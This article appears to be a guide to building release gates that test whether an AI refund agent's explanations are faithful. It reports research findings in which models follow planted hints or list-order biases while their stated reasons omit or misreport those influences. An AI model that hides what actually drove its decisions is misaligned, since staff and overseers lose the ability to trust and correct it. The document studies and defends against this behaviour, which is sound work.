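A high score shows that the decision depends on the written reasoning, although the reasoning could still omit another factor that mattered. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model that knows the answer to an easy question will give it with or without the reasoning, and the reasoning may still accurately explain why the answer is right. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. If the refund team moved to a more capable model, the agent's reliance score might drop and block the release even though its explanations were no less accurate.

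The number of model calls a truncation check needs depends on the length of the reasoning. The chains that Lanham and colleagues tested averaged four sentences, so truncating a chain at every point took about five short calls. The models in Young's study typically wrote between about 800 and 3,800 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, so a team would have to test a sample of truncation points.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) adapts the idea to agents. A second model rewrites one reasoning step to contradict the original, and the agent continues from the rewritten step. A judge then rates how similar the new answer is to the old one, from 0 to 1.

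causal sensitivity = 1 − similarity of the two answers

If the contradiction was strong but the answers are still nearly the same, the case counts as a violation. Khanzadeh reports violation rates of 96% on science questions and 20% on mathematics for a GPT-4o agent with a reversed first step. These rates are rough because, although he describes a set of 500 questions, the overall rate of 77% comes from only 30 audits.

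They also don't separate cases where the agent ignores an inserted false statement from cases where it corrects one. Khanzadeh observes that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original answer. Suppose a tester changes "the photo shows a crack" to "the photo shows no damage", and the refund agent then writes, "Looking at the photo again, there is a crack," and approves the refund. The decision still matches the stated reasons, but the score would record a violation. A team using this check should count only cases where the agent keeps the false statement and still reaches the same decision. The team should also disconnect the payment tool, as in a shadow test.

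A decision can depend on written reasoning that the explanation given to the user omits. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into the reasoning of open-weight models reliably changed their answers, but the models rarely disclosed the insertions when explaining those answers. Passing a reliance test would show that the refund agent's reasoning drives its decisions, but it would provide little evidence that the reason field that staff read is faithful.

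### Predicting what the agent will do

A useful explanation should help a reader predict what the agent would do in a slightly different case. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. If the refund agent says it refused because the box was open, a reader should expect it to approve the same request with a sealed box. To test this, the team shows a reader, usually another language model, the original request and decision, and asks whether a given edit would change the decision. The team asks once with the explanation and once without, then runs the edited request through the agent to check both predictions.

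uplift = the reader's accuracy with the explanation − the reader's accuracy without it

The second term is necessary because a good reader can often guess from the request alone.

The hard part is finding edits worth asking about. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a pipeline called CHIVE, which looks for odd behavior in ordinary use and works out its cause. CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each prompt. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each editing the prompt and measuring how often the behavior occurs in a new set of responses. Another model counts the occurrences using a yes-or-no question fixed at the start, so that all the rates are comparable. Finally, a judge rates how well the experiments support the proposed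 cause.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses (87%), it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the function returns 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed max and min to a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the parameter names rather than the arithmetic. Adding a code comment that explained what the parameters did lowered the error rate only to about 73%.

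To turn such experiments into test questions, Karvonen and colleagues ask whether an edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The right answer is yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15. They discard edits with changes between those two values so that chance variation rarely produces a wrong label.

CHIVE can also find misreported reasons that nobody planted. When asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and the reason in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The refund agent might likewise favor whichever policy rule comes first, and no one would think to test for it.

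An investigation costs about $1.90 at the most thorough setting and $0.90 at a lighter one. These figures cover the investigating model but not the model under study, which the researchers ran on their own servers. At the thorough setting, with 10 to 15 experiments of 30 responses each, the model under study produces 330 to 480 responses. Most of those were single chat replies of limited length. Running a tool-using agent that many times would add roughly $150 to $220 at 45 cents a run, the price Asgari and colleagues measured for programming tasks.

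A positive uplift shows that readers learn something true about the agent's behavior from its explanations. Today's explanations may not produce one. When Karvonen and colleagues gave readers two ordinary Qwen models' explanations of their own odd behavior, the readers predicted no better than without them. A gate can't detect a regression in a score that is already zero. But Karvonen and colleagues also cite more positive results from an earlier study of decisions based on tables of data. Refund decisions look more like those decisions than like open-ended chat, because they involve dates, prices and fixed outcomes. The refund team should therefore measure the uplift on its own agent before dismissing the check.

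### What a provider lets a team see

Some methods look inside the model instead of testing its behavior. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask whether information travels from the prompt to the answer through the written reasoning or bypasses it. One of their measures prevents the model from looking at the prompt while it answers, leaving it only the reasoning, and records how much the answer changes. Another calculates how sensitive the answer is to each word of the prompt and of the reasoning:

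shortcut score = sensitivity to the prompt ÷ sensitivity to the prompt, the reasoning and the answer together

A high score suggests that the model is answering directly from the prompt. These measures would suit a release gate because they could run on any task without a planted cue. But a team needs the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, to calculate the sensitivities or block the model's access to the prompt. Companies that sell access to a proprietary model don't release its weights, so most agent developers can't use these measures.

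Access to a model's weights might not help much yet. Karvonen and colleagues gave a reader three tools that interpret a model's internal activity and asked it to predict the effect of edits. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than from reading the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never showed that one caused the other.

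Most deployers can't read the agent's full reasoning either. OpenAI's guide for developers explains that its reasoning models work through internal tokens before they respond, and developers can request a summary of this reasoning, as in sample code from the cloud company Vercel for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's documentation states that the text it returns is a summary of Claude's reasoning and "never the raw chain of thought", and that many models omit even the summary by default. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. AWS's *Extended thinking* explains that customers who want the full text from Claude 4 models have to contact their account team.

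This rules out tests that alter the reasoning of a hosted model. A tester can't insert a mistake into encrypted text, or keep the recorded reasoning and change the request around it. Anthropic now checks that a developer returns the encrypted reasoning with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let the model continue without its earlier reasoning. The refund team could ask the agent to write its reasons in visible text before deciding, and alter those instead. But if the decision stayed the same, the agent might have made it in the hidden reasoning.

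A team can run a hint test on a summary, but the result is hard to interpret. If the summary does not mention the customer note, the agent may have left it out of its reasoning, or the summary may have omitted it. The provider can also change how it writes summaries without telling the team. Sometimes the summary is missing. A reply in an OpenAI forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, says that the older model o3 was more likely to omit summaries when a request included tools, which an agent's requests always do. Another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, reports empty summaries from three GPT-5 models at one setting. A gate that read those summaries would have recorded an acknowledgement rate of zero and blocked a good release.

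The alternative is to test only the explanation that users see, which usually gives a much lower score. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two approaches in 10,506 influenced cases from open-weight models. The reasoning mentioned the cue in 87.9% of cases, but the final answer did so in only 32.9%. The gap was largest in models such as GPT-OSS-120B. In Young's study, that model's reasoning mentioned the cue in 93% of cases, but its answers never did. Both studies detected mentions by searching for keywords, so some mentions may not show that the model acknowledged the cue's influence. Young's prompt asked models to select an answer, not to justify it, so an agent that has to fill in a reason field might do better.

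The lower figure is the relevant one for the refund team because staff read the reason field, not the hidden reasoning, so an admission that appears only in the reasoning does not help them. Testing the reason field also protects the gate from changes in how a provider summarizes the reasoning. A team that needs to test the reasoning itself can use an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which gives full access to it, as one developer notes in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

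### Matching the check to the stage of the pipeline

The table below compares the checks as the refund team would run them. The run counts follow the published set-ups and would change with the number of cues, concepts or edits.

| Check | Access needed | Agent runs per request | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims against the tool log | Logs | No extra runs | The agent did what it says it did |
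| Hint test | Inputs and outputs | 2, or 7 for six cues | The agent admits planted cues that change its decision |
| Edits to the request, with probabilities | Decision probabilities, or repeated runs | 17, or about 340 with repeated runs | Explanations mention influential details more than irrelevant ones |
| Causal effect against implied effect | Inputs and outputs | About 350 for six concepts | The reasons the agent cites are the ones that matter most |
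| Altered reasoning | Full reasoning that the tester can edit | 2 for one altered step, plus more for each further step | The decision depends on the written reasoning |
| Counterfactual simulatability with CHIVE | Inputs and outputs | 330 to 480 | Explanations help a reader predict the agent's behavior |

Only the log check uses little enough compute and gives a definite enough result to run on every saved change. The hint test could run each night or on each release candidate, since its compute needs are manageable and its score is easy to compare between versions. Matton and colleagues' method and CHIVE need too much compute to run that often, and CHIVE's results also vary too much because its investigator chooses different experiments each time. Both are better suited to an occasional audit, for instance when the team changes models.

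An audit can improve the checks that take less compute. Suppose an audit with CHIVE shows that the refund agent favors whichever policy rule comes first and never mentions this in its explanations. The team can add a step to the hint test that swaps the order of the rules in every test request. It can then check each new version for this bias with two runs per request.

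## Testing the check before it can block anything

The refund team needs evidence that a faithfulness check can tell accurate explanations from inaccurate ones before the check can stop a release. The log check is easy to test because the log shows which claims are true, but the other five are hard to test because nobody can observe what drove a decision. Researchers have tested such checks by changing a model so that they know its reasons in advance, or by asking people to label its explanations. Most published metrics did badly in these tests.

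### Models whose reasons are known

Diagnosticity is how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score ÷ all pairs

Random scoring gives 0.5 if there are no ties. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* builds the pairs by giving models false facts. One copy of a model is told that Rihanna is a researcher, and another is told that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer but an unfaithful explanation of the second's.

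They did this for four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting the objects in a category, and answering multi-step questions. The models were Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), so each metric has eight results. Six of the seven metrics are versions of checks from the previous section. The seventh, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

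| Metric | Lowest diagnosticity | Highest diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the reasoning | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Inserting a mistake | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Truncating the reasoning | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Replacing the reasoning with filler | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Inserting words into the request | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No metric beat chance in all eight. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of them. Even at its best, it failed to favor the faithful explanation in about four out of ten pairs.

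Some metrics worked on one model and failed on the other. On the fact-checking task, the filler test gave the better score to the faithful explanation in 82% of pairs with Qwen but only 28% with Gemma. A team that validated this test on Qwen and then moved its agent to Gemma would have a gate that usually gives the better score to the less faithful explanation.

The near-zero scores at the bottom of the table come from ties instead. Both metrics give each explanation a verdict rather than a graded score, so the two explanations in a pair usually tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. If a metric ties on 98 pairs and is right on the other two, its diagnosticity is 0.02, even though it never favored an unfaithful explanation. Counting each tie as half a success would give it 0.51, which better describes a metric that rarely distinguishes the two. When the researchers scored the filler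 test as pass or fail, its result for Qwen on fact-checking dropped from 0.82 to 0.01.

A hint test also gives each explanation a pass or a fail, but a release gate compares rates over hundreds of cases, so ties between individual explanations matter less. The seven metrics did not include the hint test. The closest was word insertion, and inserting a random word rarely changes the decision.

One of the four tasks, analogies, is also doubtful. The researchers checked their edits by measuring which explanation in each pair the edited model gave a higher probability. On analogies, the model favored the supposedly faithful explanation in fewer than half of the pairs, so the edits may have failed to implant the false facts. The 0.94 for CC-SHAP comes from this task. The researchers also retested four metrics on larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found no consistent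 improvement.

### Explanations that people have labeled

Human labels avoid the need for artificial edits, though people can't see inside a model either. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compares several metrics with expert labels on about 1,300 pieces of model reasoning. It reports AUROC, the probability that a metric rates a randomly chosen unfaithful explanation as more suspect than a randomly chosen faithful one. As with diagnosticity, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

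One standard metric deletes one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the answer's probability changes. It scored 0.35, well below chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover its answer when a step is missing, so its reasoning is scored as irrelevant. The metric gives a higher score to an argument built around a fixed answer, because the model may have no other way to reach that answer. They note that Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva also found below-chance scores for related metrics in May 2026, using cases with known causes. Jia and colleagues tested their own measures on two models whose ranking they could predict, and one measure reversed it.

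A language model, GPT-4o-mini, did better, scoring 0.78 when shown only the question and the full response. But judging only by whether the answer was wrong scored 0.70, because 69% of the reasoning that people had labeled unfaithful led to wrong answers (about 52% in an earlier version of the labels). The labelers could probably see which answers were wrong, which may have influenced their labels.

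A check can therefore seem to detect unfaithful explanations when it mostly detects bad decisions. The refund team already has tests for bad decisions, so it needs the faithfulness check for cases like the cracked kettle, where the refund was justified but the stated reason left out the customer note. GPT-4o-mini was better at such cases, scoring 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on wrong ones.

### Three judges, three scores

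Changing the judge in a hint test can move the acknowledgement rate more than a real change in the agent would. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave the same 10,276 influenced cases from his hint tests to three judges. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same patterns and sent every case they missed to three language models for a vote. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the cue was a reason for the answer.

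| Cases | Patterns only | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All influenced cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Professor's opinion as the cue | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer as the cue | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, all cues | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all cues | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |

The judges disagreed most about the professor's opinion. Young measures agreement between the panel method and Claude with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

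kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The panel method passed 97.3% of these explanations and Claude passed 53.9%. Two judges that passed those shares at random would agree 53.7% of the time. These two agreed 56.5% of the time, so kappa is only 0.06, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The panel method passed 883 explanations that Claude failed, and the reverse happened only twice.

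The choice of judge also changed which model ranked first. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models with the panel method and seventh with Claude as the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

The judges applied different standards. The pattern search required the explanation to mention the cue, while Claude required it to present the answer as depending on the cue. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and then that it analyzed the chemistry and also arrived at B. The pattern search passes this explanation because it mentions the professor. Claude fails it because the explanation presents the professor's opinion as a coincidence rather than a reason for the answer.

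Young considers both standards defensible and has no human labels to show which judge was right. For a release gate, dependence is the better standard because these are all influenced cases, in which the model gave a different answer without the cue. An explanation that mentions the professor but presents the answer as the model's own conclusion is therefore misleading. The refund agent might write: "This is a long-standing customer. The kettle is cracked and the order is recent, so I approve the refund." Staff would reasonably assume that the agent would have approved the refund for anyone.

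Dependence is harder to judge, though, and Claude was sometimes too lenient. When the cue was a data tag marking the answer as correct, Claude passed an explanation that mentioned only an "expected format".

A team should therefore keep the judge's model version and instructions the same, and treat any change to them as a change to the test. If the agent ran on DeepSeek-R1 and the team replaced the panel method with Claude, the acknowledgement rate would drop by 20 percentage points without any change in the agent. To compare two releases after such a switch, the team has to have the new judge score the old release's explanations too.

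### When an explanation leaves out the cue

Even a perfect judge would not settle whether omitting a cue makes an explanation unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the explanation is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation involves many influences, and a short text has to leave most of them out.

In a standard hint test on three small open models, the reasoning did not acknowledge the cue in at least 80% of the cases where the cue influenced the answer. One of the follow-up tests on those failed cases replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in about 60% in one setting. Where the answer changed, it had depended on the written reasoning, even though that reasoning never acknowledged the cue.

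They also sampled many explanations for each question. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma 3 4B would acknowledge it was nearly 90%. They take this as a sign that the model could report the influence but often left it out. More samples made little difference for the small models when the cue was a data tag or a mark beside the answer, so brevity is a weaker explanation for those omissions.

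Their most direct evidence comes from swapping the reasoning. They took the reasoning that a model wrote after seeing the hint and attached it to the original question without the hint:

indirect effect = probability of the hinted answer with the swapped reasoning − its probability with the original reasoning

The test used only reasoning that did not mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint had changed the models' written reasoning, which then changed their answers.

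This is good evidence that reasoning can matter without naming the cue, but it doesn't help the staff at the refund desk much. Suppose the customer note leads the agent to argue that a small scratch counts as damage, and the agent approves the refund because of that argument. The explanation would pass a reliance test because the decision depends on the written reasons, but staff would not learn that the agent treats the same scratch differently for other customers. One explanation in 16 would mention the note, but staff read only one.

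Zaman and Srivastava accept that a hint test is a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence, but they object to calling the result faithfulness. The refund team can meet this objection by calling its score an acknowledgement rate. An explanation that doesn't mention the note still lacks information staff need, but the reasons it does give may be real.

### Whether newer models still follow hints

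A hint test works only if its cues change the model's decisions, and Anthropic has reported that its newer models rarely follow such cues. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, Anthropic said that in some settings the model used clues in the prompt "essentially not at all". Four months later, in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company said it no longer had a viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls this a "vanishing signal problem", in which tests that depend on a model's mistakes stop working as models make fewer of them.

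A July 2026 replication found that the signal was weaker but still present. It tested thirty models, including ten Claude models, on six types of hint, and all thirty sometimes followed incorrect hints. Newer Claude models did so less often than older ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still followed a mark beside the wrong option on 24% of the questions where the mark could have changed its answer.

The models followed hints more often when the hinted answer was correct, but they were less likely to acknowledge doing so in those cases. The typical gap in acknowledgement was 34 percentage points. Some of this gap arose because models solved the problem on a second attempt without needing the hint. After the replication dropped questions that a model sometimes got right unaided, the gap was 19 points. This suggests that the refund agent may be most likely to omit the customer note when the refund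 was justified anyway.

The results for correct hints come from small samples, because a correct hint can change an answer only if the model was wrong without it. That left most models with 14 to 63 general-knowledge questions and all of them with 11 to 83 science questions. For many of the newest models, the judge also had only a summary of the reasoning.

The replication did not reproduce earlier figures for DeepSeek-R1. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in 2025 that the model acknowledged hints in 39% of cases. In the replication, it acknowledged hints far more often and followed incorrect ones far less often. The choice of judge seems to explain part of the difference in acknowledgment, because using the older model Claude 3 Opus as the judge gave a rate close to the original. The drop in following incorrect hints has no known explanation. The hosting company probably did not cause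 it, since runs through two hosts gave similar results.

Researchers still use hint tests. *CRoS* (2026) plants wrong answers in questions that the model otherwise gets right, so researchers can attribute a switch to the hint rather than to the model's own errors. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. Refund decisions have only two outcomes, so the refund team would have to run each request several times without the cue to see how often the decision changes by chance.

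The team can also measure whether its own agent still responds to cues. If a cue changed only one decision in fifty, rather than the one in four assumed so far, finding 200 influenced cases would take 20,000 runs and cost $9,000 instead of $720. Using borderline requests should raise the rate, because an agent is easier to sway when the policy doesn't settle the decision. If there are still too few influenced cases, the team should report that the test no longer works, not that the agent passed it.

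### Validating the refund team's check

The team can validate its check by planting known causes for decisions in two copies of its own agent. It disconnects the payment tool from both copies, then instructs copy A to refuse a refund if the customer has opened the box, and copy B to refuse if the customer bought the item in a sale. Each copy is told to approve all other requests. The team then sends both copies 100 refund requests for opened sale items, such as discounted headphones with a broken seal. Both copies should refuse, but for different reasons.

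Next, the team confirms that the planted causes work. It runs each request five times as written, five times with a sealed box and five times with the item at full price. Copy A should approve only when the box is sealed, and copy B only when the item is at full price. The team keeps only the requests that follow this pattern in nearly every run and replaces the rest. The team checks this because the edits in the analogy task may not have worked. The 3,000 runs cost $1,350, at 45 cents each.

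Someone then writes two explanations for each request, one giving the opened box as the reason for the refusal and the other giving the sale. Each is true for one copy and false for the other, so 100 requests produce 200 true and 200 false explanations, with the same sentences in both groups. A judge that relies on how convincing an explanation sounds will score no better than chance, so only a check that uses evidence about the agent's behavior can pass.

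The team should add harder examples. Some explanations should mention the real cause but deny its role, such as "The box was open, but I refused because this was a sale item." These test whether the judge accepts an explanation just because it mentions the cause. Others should blame a detail that made no difference. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adopts the rule that an explanation should mention a cue if and only if the cue changed the decision. A hint test checks only whether explanations mention cues that changed the decision, so an agent that blamed the customer note for every decision would get a perfect score.

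Explanations written to order may also make the test too easy. Angdembay and colleagues asked models to justify a given answer, then trained detectors on the models' internal activity as they processed those justifications. The detectors recognized this kind of false reasoning but not the kind that people had labeled unfaithful. Detectors trained on hint-test cases did transfer in some settings. The refund team should therefore also collect explanations that the two copies write themselves, and ask two people who know the planted causes to label them.

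The results apply only to causes like the planted ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* makes this point about all such labels, which depend on the task and on the change the researchers made. An agent may report a rule in its instructions much more easily than a habit from training, such as a preference for polite customers.

The team now runs the check on all the explanations and calculates two rates:

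hit rate = false explanations that the check flags ÷ all false explanations

false-alarm rate = true explanations that the check flags ÷ all true explanations

A test of the check should report both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate, because overall accuracy can hide a useless check. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge with their own labels on 100 cases where a cue had influenced the answer, and it agreed with them on 80. Their percentages imply that 16 of the explanations admitted the cue. The judge credited 14 explanations with admitting it, so the acknowledgement rate looked about right, but only 5 of those 14 did. It flagged 75 of the 84 explanations that hid the cue (a hit rate of 89%) and 11 of the 16 that admitted it (a false-alarm rate of 69%). Failing every explanation would have been more accurate, at 84%. GPT-4o, which they also tried as a judge, was 87% accurate but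 recognized only 4 of the 16.

The two rates show how much of a real decline would appear in the acknowledgement rate:

drop in the score = real drop × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the refund team's check flags 176 of the 200 false explanations (88%) and 14 of the 200 true ones (7%). If a new version of the agent acknowledges the cue in 20 fewer cases out of 200, the score will drop by about 16 cases. With Zaman and Srivastava's first judge, it would drop by about 4, which chance variation could easily hide. A team can correct its score for known judge errors when it sets a threshold, but no correction will make such a weak signal reliable.

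The team sets a threshold for each rate before it runs the validation, so that the results can't influence the choice. As a starting point, it might require a hit rate of at least 80% and a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. A team whose agent handles large payments may want a higher hit rate, and a team that releases every day may tolerate fewer false alarms.

The check should meet both standards even after allowing for sampling error. With 200 false explanations, a measured hit rate of 88% means the true rate is probably at least 83%, which meets the standard. But a measured false-alarm rate of 7% could mean a true rate of 11%, which is too high, so the check can't block releases yet. If the measured rate stayed at 7%, testing 400 true explanations would be just enough to meet the standard. The team could also improve the judge's instructions, but would then need to test them on new explanations,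 because it would have fitted the instructions to the old ones.

Both rates can differ between groups of cases. Young's judges nearly agreed on some cues and disagreed widely on others, and GPT-4o-mini was worse at judging wrong answers than correct ones. The refund team should calculate the rates separately for each cue, and for justified and unjustified decisions. If the check works for supervisors' opinions but not for customer notes, only its score for supervisors' opinions should be able to block a release.

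A check that passes on one model may fail on another, as the filler test did between Qwen and Gemma. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the existing detectors of unfaithful reasoning it tested lost at least 0.15 AUROC under new conditions, such as another subject, model or language. A new model is also one of the changes most likely to affect explanations, so the team has to repeat the validation on the new model before comparing the two versions' scores. Rerunning the two copies costs another $1,350, and judging 400 explanations adds about $2 at Young's price of half a cent each.

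## Setting the threshold

Once a check has passed validation, the team has to decide which scores should stop a release. It can require a minimum score, set a limit on how far the new version can score below the current one, or compare the two versions case by case. Each rule protects against a different kind of failure and needs more test cases than most teams run.

### A fixed floor

*Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes a gate that grew out of work with a large bank. The gate required 85% numerical accuracy on 150 questions from FinanceBench, a test set about company filings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered 122 questions correctly, or 81.3%, so it failed.

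That result does not show that the model's true accuracy is below 85%, because another 150 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit an observed score:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 122 out of 150 (81.3%), the interval runs from about 74% to 87%, which includes the 85% floor. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 85% would score 81.3% or lower in about one run in eight and would fail this gate about half the time.

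Blocking the release may still have been right for a bank that wants evidence of 85% accuracy, because this run did not provide it. A score of 86% would not have provided it either, yet the gate would have passed that score. To show with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 85%, the model would have to answer about 90% of the 150 questions correctly. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict for such cases. A version passes if the whole confidence interval is above the floor, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. The FinanceBench run would be inconclusive under this rule.

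Smaller samples are even less informative. De Jesus also reports that a specialized prompt raised accuracy from 90% to 100% on a ten-question sample, a difference of one question. The team sensibly counts only full runs as evidence for review.

A fixed floor protects against slow decline because its reference point never moves, but the refund agent could fall from 80% to 71% in one release and still be above a floor of 70%. The floor also depends on the judge. Only the most lenient of Young's three judges gave the same explanations a score above 75%.

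### No worse than the current release

A non-inferiority test checks whether the new version is worse than the current one by more than a set margin. The team starts by assuming that it is, and ships the new version only if the data rule that out. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends setting the margin in advance and keeping it small enough that any smaller loss would not matter in practice. Suppose the refund team chooses a margin of five percentage points.

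Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) distinguish this test from two rules that look similar in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. In the formulas below, d is the new score minus the current score, m is the margin, and SE is the standard error of d, which measures how much d varies by chance.

- Point estimate: ship if d ≥ −m
- No detected harm: ship if d + 1.645 × SE ≥ −m
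- Non-inferiority: ship if d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −m

The table shows the results of the three formulas for the refund agent, with 200 influenced cases for each version. The lowest passing score is based on a score of 160 for the current release. The other columns are based on a true rate of 80% for the current release, with both versions' scores varying by chance.

| Rule | Lowest passing score | Chance that an equally good version ships | Chance that a version 10 points worse ships |
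|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 150 | About 90% | About 13% |
| No detected harm | 136 | Over 99% | About 70% |
| Non-inferiority | 163 | About 36% | Under 1% |

A "no detected harm" rule rarely blocks a good version, but a team can pass it more easily by running fewer cases, because that increases the standard error. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the new version's loss on one group of cases was just over the tolerance. With 512 examples per group and 32 groups, the no-detected-harm rule let this version ship in 99.7% of trials, a point-estimate rule in 41%, and an exact non-inferiority test in 2.6%.

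Non-inferiority tests have the opposite weakness. With 200 cases, the new refund agent would have to score higher than the current one to show that it is not much worse. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they tested their procedure on small networks that classify handwritten digits. With only 35 to 37 examples of each digit and a margin of three points, the gate kept the old network in every run, even when further training had improved average accuracy.

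A team with too few cases for a non-inferiority test may have to use the point estimate, but it should still allow a margin. If it required 160 out of 200, an agent whose true rate was still 80% would fail nearly half the time.

### Slow decline

Small losses can still add up when each release only has to stay within the allowed margin of the previous one. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, because each drug in a series can be slightly worse than the one before.

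*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated how diagnostic software can get worse through a series of approved updates. In the simulation, a manufacturer kept submitting versions that were slightly worse on one measure and better by half as much on the other, alternating which measure declined. A policy that tested each version only against the last approved one ended with software that was clearly worse on both measures than the original. Policies that tested each version against every earlier approved version prevented this.

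Testing only against the original version was not enough either. In another simulation, where the software first improved and then fluctuated, this policy let through versions that had lost the improvements. But when every proposed version was a large improvement, one of the stricter policies ended about 4% behind the policy that tested only against the last release.

For the refund team, the simplest protection is to combine the margin with a fixed floor, much as Breck and colleagues combine tight and loose limits. The team could also compare each candidate with the best earlier release, but it should run that release again on new cases rather than use its recorded score. If ten releases all had a true rate of 80%, the highest of their ten scores on 200 cases would be about 84% by luck alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cumulative budget, which might allow a total loss of five points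 over a year.

### Comparing case by case

Neither a floor nor a margin on the total score detects a version that gains some cases and loses others. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how common this is by running 2,000 exam questions ten times each on successive versions of two open models. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. Over half of the questions were too easy or too hard to show a change, but among the rest, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. Qwen 2.5 scored 2.8 points lower than Qwen 3, and the corresponding figures for Qwen 3 were 47% and 39%.

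These results required repeated runs. A single run per question missed 42% of the reliable changes and flagged 25% of the questions that had not changed. The refund team would have the same problem. If the agent acknowledges the cue 80% of the time in every case, running the same version twice on 200 cases will show about 32 lost acknowledgements and 32 new ones, so a gate that blocked on any lost case would block every release.

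Case-by-case comparison works best for a short list of cases that must not get worse, such as large refunds where an omitted reason once led staff to approve a wrong payment. The team can run each of these cases ten times on each version and block the release if acknowledgements fall from, say, ten to four. For other cases, a list of losses is more useful for investigating a failure than for deciding whether to block the release.

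### How many cases the gate needs

Suppose the refund team wants to detect a fall in the acknowledgement rate from 80% to 75%. It accepts a 5% chance of blocking a version that has not changed, and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall of this size. The normal distribution turns these error rates into the values 1.645 and 0.842. The number of influenced cases needed for each version is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25] ÷ (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 860

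The two products in the square brackets measure the chance variation in each version's score. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, halving the fall the team wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. With the 200 cases assumed so far, the gate would catch a five-point fall only about a third of the time. The smallest fall it could reliably detect is about 11 points, from 80% to 69%.

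If one request in ten is influenced, finding 860 influenced cases takes about 8,600 requests. At two runs per request, testing one version takes 17,200 runs and costs $7,740 at 45 cents each. One in ten is a cautious assumption, since the average share of influenced runs in Young's hint tests ranged from 20.2% to 44.6% across models. At those rates, the test would need between about 1,900 and 4,300 requests. But Young's cues were unusually explicit, and newer models may follow them less often.

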